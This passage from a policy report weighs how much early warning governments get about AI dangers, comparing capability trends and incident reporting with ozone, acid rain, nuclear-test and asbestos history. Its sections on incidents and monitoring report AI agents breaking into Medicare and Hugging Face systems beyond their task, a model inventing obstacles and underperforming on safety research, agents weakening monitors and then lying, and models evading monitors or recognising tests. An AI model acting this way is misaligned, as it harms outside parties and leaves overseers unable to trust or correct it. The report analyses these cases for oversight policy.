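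An alarm set that low would go off very often. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete attacks that take an expert 40 hours, an alarm at 1/181 of that level would go off at about 13 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, already had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. Governments would have had to begin treaty negotiations over a model that people mostly used for office work and programming, without knowing whether time horizons would double another seven times. After a few alarms like that, they would probably stop responding.

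The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, T. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Using METR's data, the institute also calculated that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months over the same period, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested cyberattack skills with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

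| Trend | T, in months | Warning if A = H/4 and D = 2 months | Alarm level needed for 28 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI, November 2025 | 8.0 | 14.0 months | 1/13 of H |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research | 5.7 | 9.4 months | 1/38 of H |
| Cyber, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 7.4 months | 1/84 of H |
| Software, METR data without Mythos Preview | 4.2 | 6.4 months | 1/141 of H |
| Software, METR data with Mythos Preview | 4.0 | 6.0 months | 1/181 of H |

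The last row shows the newest of these trends and gives the same six months as the worked example. AISI's revision is more troubling than any single row, because a government that had planned in November for 14 months of warning would have found in February that it had about seven.

### How far to trust the estimate

Researchers know the pace of progress better than they know how close a model is to a given level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months (T = 4),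 the alarm could come almost five months too early or too late, and a delay that long could use up most of a six-month warning.

Estimates for single models are even noisier. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months (T = 4).

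The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. AISI has only six cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Once a model reaches the top of a test's scale, testers cannot tell whether it is just past the alarm level or nearly at the harmful one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

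Another problem is that the formula treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, very low alarm levels give somewhat less warning than the formula suggests. The 13-minute alarm is within the 2 to 30 minute range, so a model could pass through about one of the 7.5 expected doublings almost at once.

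In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that time horizons exaggerate the danger because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping only with much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support to this. It reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The agents were still failing more than half of these tasks eight months after METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6.

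If Naam is right, alarms based on benchmarks go off earlier than necessary, which gives governments more time but also produces more false alarms. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks than for research. An attacker can try the same attack on a thousand companies and needs to succeed only once, so a model that usually fails at messy real work could still be dangerous.

A sudden jump in capability can leave no warning time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above AISI's trend, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. If the best existing model is below the alarm level and the next one is already at the harmful level, no doublings occur in between. The formula then gives W = −D, which means the alarm comes after the danger.

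Expert forecasts do not solve this problem, because they can underestimate progress. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon of any AI model was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous record holder, then reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low.

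Even the two months allowed for D may be too short. METR says it needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, can take much longer to publish the results, and skips some models. At one point its public list had no figure for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had broken AISI's trend. Developers also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a harmful ability may exist for some time before outsiders can test for it.

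### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

An incident report can give early warning of a large accident if a smaller one happens first and someone notices it and tells the people who can act.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. They included an attack on Hugging Face and intrusions into American government websites. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

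The best-documented case is a break-in by an AI agent at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

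| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email to the Australian government | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The dates for the first two periods come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Together, these periods make up the 84-day delay that angered the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour. It said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

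The Australian government was slow too. Its own systems had not detected the break-in, and when OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips, nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents released to parliament, reports that the agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until four days later.

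The whole delay was 93 days. If D in the worked example were that long, the warning would fall from six months to five.

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents, or soon will:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 after a death, 15 for other serious harm |
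| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems will matter little before December 2027, when most duties for those systems begin. The United States has no general federal deadline. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security, but it has not become law, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

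All of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have saved 15 of the 93 days, and a 72-hour limit would have saved 27. Neither would have shortened the 54 days when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A duty to search internal test records within a week, for example, would have saved more time than any of the deadlines in force.

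The definitions of an incident also leave gaps. California counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California. Australia has no dedicated AI law yet, although its government wants to introduce one in 2027. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University suggests starting with existing laws against computer intrusion. A company could be punished for a breach under those laws, but that might also make it less eager to look for one.

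In October three American agencies, including the standards agency NIST, published a broader definition. It covers any case in which AI agents take significant actions without instructions and compromise the limits their operator has set. The Medicare breach appears to fit, but the agencies' advice is voluntary.

### Monitoring, and models that recognise tests

Monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Developers run automated systems that read an agent's actions and written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. This approach looked promising in 2025. METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report*, 2025).

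A year later OpenAI found a problem that its monitors had mostly missed. On 20 August 2026 staff reported that GPT-6 Astra kept abandoning workable solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for safety research. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly with a different model. OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content but were presented either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

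In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that in most of the sessions that worried staff, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors raised no alarm. People noticed the problem because the work was going badly. OpenAI published its findings on 4 November, 76 days after the first reports.

OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or deliberately obstructing safety research. The gap almost disappeared when the company excluded cases where the model's reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt, so excessive caution is the simplest explanation. OpenAI could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. For early detection, however, the effect matters more than the motive, because developers increasingly use AI to build and run safety tests. A model that does this work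 badly without obvious signs can leave them with a weak test and a reassuring result.

AI models can also weaken or evade the monitoring meant to catch them. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's monitoring during two coding tasks, and that one of them had then denied it. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra-class models to avoid detection, they could sometimes evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, but Astra may have been harder to catch when it did.

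Good test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that such recognition was becoming more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI later reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model exceeds its authority when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers should turn accidents into tests in this way, and the improvement may be real. But GPT-6 Astra also removed a monitor in October and denied it. The two results do not contradict each other, because the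 test measured a different kind of misbehaviour, but they show that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

### Which dangers give usable warning

Cyberattacks by people who misuse AI give the most usable warning. Testers can measure the skill directly, two research groups have published trends for it, and the most capable models are usually closed at first. When attackers need a model they can download and alter, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives governments warning time. AISI puts that lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber abilities, down from 6 to 10 for earlier open-weight models. If measuring and reporting take two months, governments have about 2 to 5 months left. Nobody has to predict a new ability for this estimate, since the closed model already has it, but the estimate assumes that nobody steals the closed model or gets around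 its safeguards.

Tests for biological weapons risk give a less useful warning. Companies sensibly added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests, but governments could not use those tests to predict when the danger would arrive. Nobody can calculate W without a measured trend and an agreed harmful level, so the danger might be two months or ten years away.

A speedup in AI research is harder to detect in time, even though developers measure it closely. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on this danger and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. It objected that the company had used a staff survey and neglected the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it. Six months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3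 to 3 times.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Cotra read the results as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its safety policy. If so, the clearest outside warning was supposed to come before Anthropic crossed that threshold but came afterward.

This acceleration would also shorten the warning for other dangers. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, an alarm at a quarter of the harmful level would come four months ahead instead of eight.

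Loss of control over an AI system may come without warning. The risk depends on how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of that if the model can recognise tests. Accidents such as the Hugging Face attack are useful warnings because nobody staged them, but a small accident may not come before a serious one. The danger can also begin before most safety rules apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were in internal tests, so a rule that applied only after a model's release would not have covered either case.

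Six months of warning would be enough for the 60-day trigger clause or for an order under powers a government already has, but it would not have been enough for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which took nine months to draft.

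## Ozone, acid rain and nuclear tests: measurement before agreement

Measuring a danger warns governments and may also shorten later negotiations, because delegates who accept the same figures have less to argue about. Acid rain and nuclear testing are good tests of this idea, since governments monitored both for years before agreeing to the limits that the monitoring was meant to support. The ozone case followed this sequence less neatly than people tend to remember.

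### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last for 40 to 150 years and drift upwards until ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy an ozone molecule and emerge from the reactions unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many molecules.

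By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Even so, the United States banned most of them in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These governments acted on a theory, but the bans cost little because manufacturers could switch to cheap propellants such as butane. CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, and governments mostly did not restrict them.

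International talks began in 1982. The countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity and proposed a cap for everyone. Neither side would accept the other's rule, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. Governments promised to do research, share data and keep working on a protocol.

Two months later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. By 1984 the layer above their station at Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Researchers using computer models had expected only small changes for at least another decade. Farman and colleagues pointed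 out that those models described the atmosphere at 30° north, and that people had accepted the results as global estimates by default. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

Molina and Rowland's 1974 hypothesis was right about chlorine but did not predict where the damage would appear first. They had considered only reactions between gases, and the Antarctic losses turned out to depend on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

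| Date | Decision | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC sprays | A theory, with no measured loss |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without limits on CFCs | The same |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: richer countries to halve their CFC use by 1998–99 | A measured loss over Antarctica, cause unproven |
| June 1990 | London: richer countries to stop by 2000 | A measured loss, with chlorine established as the cause |
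| November 1992 | Copenhagen: richer countries to stop by 1996 | Further losses, also outside Antarctica |

States adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the Antarctic paper appeared. The discovery surely added urgency, but it did not start the negotiations, which had begun three years earlier. Governments also agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic loss. The aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. Better evidence had a clearer effect on the later decision to replace the halving with a complete phase-out.

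The protocol made that tightening easy. Its parties could vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the new schedule bound all of them without further ratification. Expert panels had to review the science at least every four years, so new measurements reached the parties regularly. The protocol took effect once 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, which ensured that the main consumers had joined without giving any single small state a veto.

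Cheap substitutes, which people often credit for the protocol's success, were available for spray cans in 1987 but still years away for refrigerators and most other uses. Companies developed these later substitutes partly because they expected rules. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when American regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it came out in support of international limits. DuPont also stood to gain from a limit, which would push customers towards newer and more expensive chemicals that it was well placed to sell.

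The availability of substitutes for ozone-depleting gases seriously weakens any comparison with AI. A manufacturer can change the gas in a refrigerator and still sell the refrigerator, but a frontier model's dangerous ability is often the one customers want, since a model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

The ozone rules were late. The 1974 paper gave at most about five years' warning, since ozone over Halley began to fall in the late 1970s, but the first binding international cuts took effect in January 1989, fourteen and a half years after the paper. The delay was tolerable because the damage is reversible, though slowly, and scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 state around the middle of this century.

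### The hidden production of CFC-11

The protocol required all countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that unreported production was continuing.

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling at a steady rate for a decade, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels also began to rise and fall with those of industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. Estimates based on these measurements put the rise in annual emissions at about 13,000 tonnes, from 54,000 to 67,000.

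Other explanations fit less well. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old insulating foam also leaks CFC-11, but the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years to explain the increase. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the gas probably came from unreported new production.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and others traced much of the increase to two Chinese provinces, and China planned its own monitoring network, according to *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery*. By the end of that year, emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level after Chinese authorities stepped up inspections.

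Detection of cheating rarely works better than this. Scientists thousands of kilometres away showed that the official reports were wrong, without asking any factory for access. Even so, the finding was published more than five years after the increase began.

### Acid rain

In the late 1960s the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from foreign chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes, but the countries he blamed were not convinced. In 1972 eleven Western European countries began a joint measurement programme through the OECD. By 1977 it had shown that sulphur crossed borders in large quantities and that several countries received more from abroad than from their own sources.

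European governments then set up a permanent programme, EMEP, that also covered the communist east. EMEP scientists sample air and rain, collect national emission figures and use weather data to estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in each of the others. In November 1979 governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It supported EMEP but set no numerical target for cutting emissions. Its first protocol, in 1984, dealt only with paying for the monitoring.

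The first sulphur protocol followed in July 1985, eight years after EMEP began. Each party promised to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The cross-border option suited the Soviet Union, which did not want to reveal or restrict all activity deep inside its territory.

The 30 per cent target had little to do with the monitoring. It was a round figure that applied to everyone, although the EMEP estimates showed that some countries did far more damage to their neighbours than others. The politics changed mainly because West Germany, a large emitter that had resisted cuts, began to support them in 1982, when its own forests seemed to be dying. Britain had the same EMEP figures and refused to sign, and the United States and Poland also stayed out. Several of the governments that did sign were already burning less coal and oil,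 so they had to do little more to keep the promise.

EMEP had more influence on the second sulphur protocol, in 1994, after 17 years of measurement. By then scientists had mapped how much acid different soils and lakes could tolerate. Negotiators combined those maps with the EMEP estimates to give each country its own target, and this time Britain signed. The shared figures were therefore most useful for deciding how much each country should cut, once most governments had accepted that cuts were needed.

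### The nuclear test ban of 1963

The superpowers argued in the 1950s about whether to begin with rules or detection. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the Soviet Union first wanted to ban nuclear tests and set up controls afterwards, because it feared that inspectors would be spies. The United States wanted the controls first, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret.

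Fallout from tests in the air was easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, since the only sign of a well-contained explosion is a tremor that may look like an earthquake. In July 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva, and within two months they recommended a worldwide network of about 170 stations. They had seismic records from only one contained underground test, but they expected the network to identify 90% of events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

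The experts' agreement did not last. In January 1959 American delegates said new tests showed that the network would work that well only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the true number at roughly zero. American physicists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Soviet delegates asked why a government that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

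The Americans wanted more inspections when they trusted the instruments less. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10 visits a year to suspicious sites, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept only 2 or 3. That July the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and agreed in ten days to ban all others. The treaty had no verification clause because each country could watch for tests in the air with its own equipment.

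Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists had reached the standard that Washington wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban. If they are right, this is a strong warning against delaying agreement until detection is adequate, because the people judging what was adequate were badly wrong.

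The limits of seismology were only part of the reason a complete test ban was delayed. Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for one, and the American military chiefs supported even the partial ban only on condition that underground testing continued. Governments did not hurry to resume negotiations once the instruments were good enough. Seismologists could say how small an explosion they could identify, but whether that was sufficient was a political question, and opponents of a ban could always demand better detection.

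### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists kept working on how to monitor nuclear tests while diplomacy was stalled. After an expert meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design one.

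Joining the Group committed a government to very little. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, explains that governments did not see its work as a substitute for negotiations or a promise to begin them. The Group met for four weeks a year, and by 1978 it had a basic design for a network of more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to analyse the data.

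Three trials followed. In the first, in 1984, stations in 37 countries sent measurements to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The second, in 1991, added full digital recordings, and the third, from 1995, ran a prototype of the final system. The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so rival states could learn to exchange and interpret data without revealing anything about their weapons.

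Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994. Under their mandate, negotiators were to take the Group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. During the talks, the third trial was already showing how the network would perform, as NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) discusses. The conference needed unanimity but ended in August 1996 without it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). The talks had lasted 32 months, only slightly longer than those for an average regional trade deal.

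The CTBTO, which runs the network today, and Dahlman, who chaired the Group for its last 13 years, both believe the early technical work built confidence and made agreement easier. Both have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because the delegates of 1994 had a tested design, while those of 1958 had one set of seismic records. The preparation doesn't explain why the talks began after the Group had waited more than 17 years. That had much more to do with the end of the Cold War.

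### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by all of 44 named states, so any one of them can block it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states have ratified it. If the Montreal Protocol had used the same rule, a single government could have blocked the cuts in CFCs.

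The monitoring network operates provisionally anyway. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, says it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the 5 kilotons that experts hoped for in 1958, and that it picked up all six tests North Korea has declared. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than a dozen took place in the past three decades. Most governments therefore obey a rule that does not formally bind them, probably in part because they would likely be caught breaking it.

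However, the network can't settle every suspicion. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two tiny tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, but Floyd (2026) said they were far below the size it can identify. China denies the accusation. Other states could request a short-notice inspection of the site only once the treaty is in force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the available data are inconclusive, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to the allegations. Without a right to inspect, an ambiguous signal can weaken the norm against testing that the network is supposed to protect.

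### What carries over to AI

Shared figures can give governments one less thing to dispute, and they occasionally convince a government that it is being harmed too. But governments need a common unit to share figures, and there is no agreed unit for AI abilities. METR's time horizon comes closest, but it covers mainly software tasks and is very imprecise for the strongest models.

The unit used to set a limit might not have to measure the danger very accurately. In 1960 both superpowers were willing in principle to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 on a seismic scale. American experts thought this corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it turned out to be about 10 at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet one, so the limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union. Both sides could still have read the same magnitude from their instruments. An AI threshold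 could work similarly if institutes in different countries reliably got the same score, even if nobody knew exactly how much danger it represented. But a country put at a disadvantage by the error would want to renegotiate as soon as it found out.

Detecting violations is harder with AI because private developers hold most of the data. Anyone can sample the air for CFC-11, but the abilities of an unreleased model leave no trace outside the company that built it. Companies also have secrets to protect, and governments support them in this. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because it might expose proprietary information.

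Large data centres are easier to observe from outside than an AI system's abilities, so a treaty limiting computing power could borrow more from the test ban than one limiting abilities.

AI differs from these cases most in how fast it changes. The Group's 1978 design still worked in 1996 because explosions shook the ground in the same way, but tests of AI abilities can become too easy within a few years. A five-year delay like the one in catching the CFC-11 producers would also be disastrous for a fast-growing ability. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the ability would double 15 times in five years, multiplying by more than 30,000 if the trend continued.

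Governments would do better to prepare the parts of a monitoring system that go out of date slowly, such as secure ways to run a test on another country's model, common formats for logs and incident reports, and a register of chips. They can also copy the Group's use of earthquakes. American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on open-weight models, which both can already download, and find out why their results differ before anything depends on them.

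## Asbestos, mad cow disease and pandemics: warnings and slow responses

The warning time W starts only when someone able to act recognises an alarm, which can be decades after somebody first raises it. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) collect such cases. Every case study in the 2001 volume concerns a warning that proved right. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, reports that the 2001 editors asked industry for examples of warnings that proved wrong and received no suitable ones. Cases chosen this way can show why governments ignored good warnings, but not how often they do so.

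### A century of warnings about asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people from the same workroom. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to limit dust. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers.

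British factory inspectors looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers probably didn't have much better evidence, but they would have had to pay claims if the danger was real.

In the first proper health study, in 1930, two government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers. They found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, but in none of those who had done so for less than four. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report but only a year after the study. Gee and Greenberg think that inspectors could have done such surveys soon after the first warnings, so better monitoring might have brought controls decades earlier.

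It would have helped much less after 1931. The new rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who installed asbestos, many of whom breathed in more dust. The authorities prosecuted only two offenders between 1931 and 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, an otherwise very rare cancer that usually kills within a year. Of the 47 people whose cases they studied, 45 had been exposed to asbestos, some while playing on waste dumps as children.

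Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, but asbestos stayed cheap because its makers did not pay for most of the illness it caused. Some doctors defended asbestos for a long time. In *Asbestos*, an article in a journal of industrial medicine, Murray (1990) still considered it useful to society if properly controlled. Britain decided on a complete ban in 1998 and the EU followed in 1999, giving member states until 2005 to apply it. By then researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in the EU over the following 35 years.

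The disease's long delay also made the evidence easy to dispute. Workers fell ill 10 to 40 years after breathing the dust, and by then factories had usually become cleaner. Manufacturers could say that the deaths reflected old conditions and that current ones were safe, and nobody could disprove this for another few decades. In the 1980s workers were still citing the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party as evidence of safety, which left out the people asbestos had killed. AI developers can make a similar argument over much shorter periods, because by the time outsiders finish studying a model's failures, the company often has a newer model with different safeguards.

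### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government pathologists identified it quickly, in November 1986, when only a few cows had fallen ill. Within thirteen months, a government epidemiologist had traced it to feed that contained the remains of other animals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1986 | Government pathologists identify BSE |
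| June 1987 | Officials tell ministers |
| July 1988 | Britain bans feeding cattle and sheep with the remains of such animals |
| February 1989 | An expert committee judges a risk to people most unlikely |
| November 1989 | Britain bans cattle brain, spinal cord and some other organs from human food |
| May 1990 | Vets report a similar disease in a cat |
| March 1996 | The government announces a probable link to deaths in people |

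The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible both for supporting farmers and for protecting people who ate their products. In the first half of 1987 its officials restricted information about BSE, mainly because they worried about exports and the political effects. Other scientists therefore learned of the disease later than they could have.

The expert committee, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, based its judgement on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that people had lived with for more than two centuries without apparent harm. The inference was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. The committee also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was mistaken, but ministers mostly repeated the reassuring part. After the cat's death suggested that BSE could infect other species, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front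 of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 Britain's health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that exposure to BSE (mad cow disease) was the most likely explanation. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk to be remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. This attitude also weakened existing rules. The ban on brain and spinal cord in food was a good precaution, adopted more than six years before anyone showed that BSE could harm people. But slaughterhouse staff who kept hearing that beef was safe had little reason to be thorough, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses. The feed ban was also imperfect,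 because mills went on using animal remains in pig and poultry feed, and small amounts got into cattle feed. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the feed ban developed BSE.

More monitoring of people would not have shown much sooner that mad cow disease could infect humans. Britain set up a unit in 1990 to watch for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and it found the new form within months of the first patients' diagnoses. By then the patients had been infected for years. If a danger takes that long to become visible, governments have to decide beforehand what they will do while they don't know whether people are at risk.

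### COVID-19 and the weeks after the alarm

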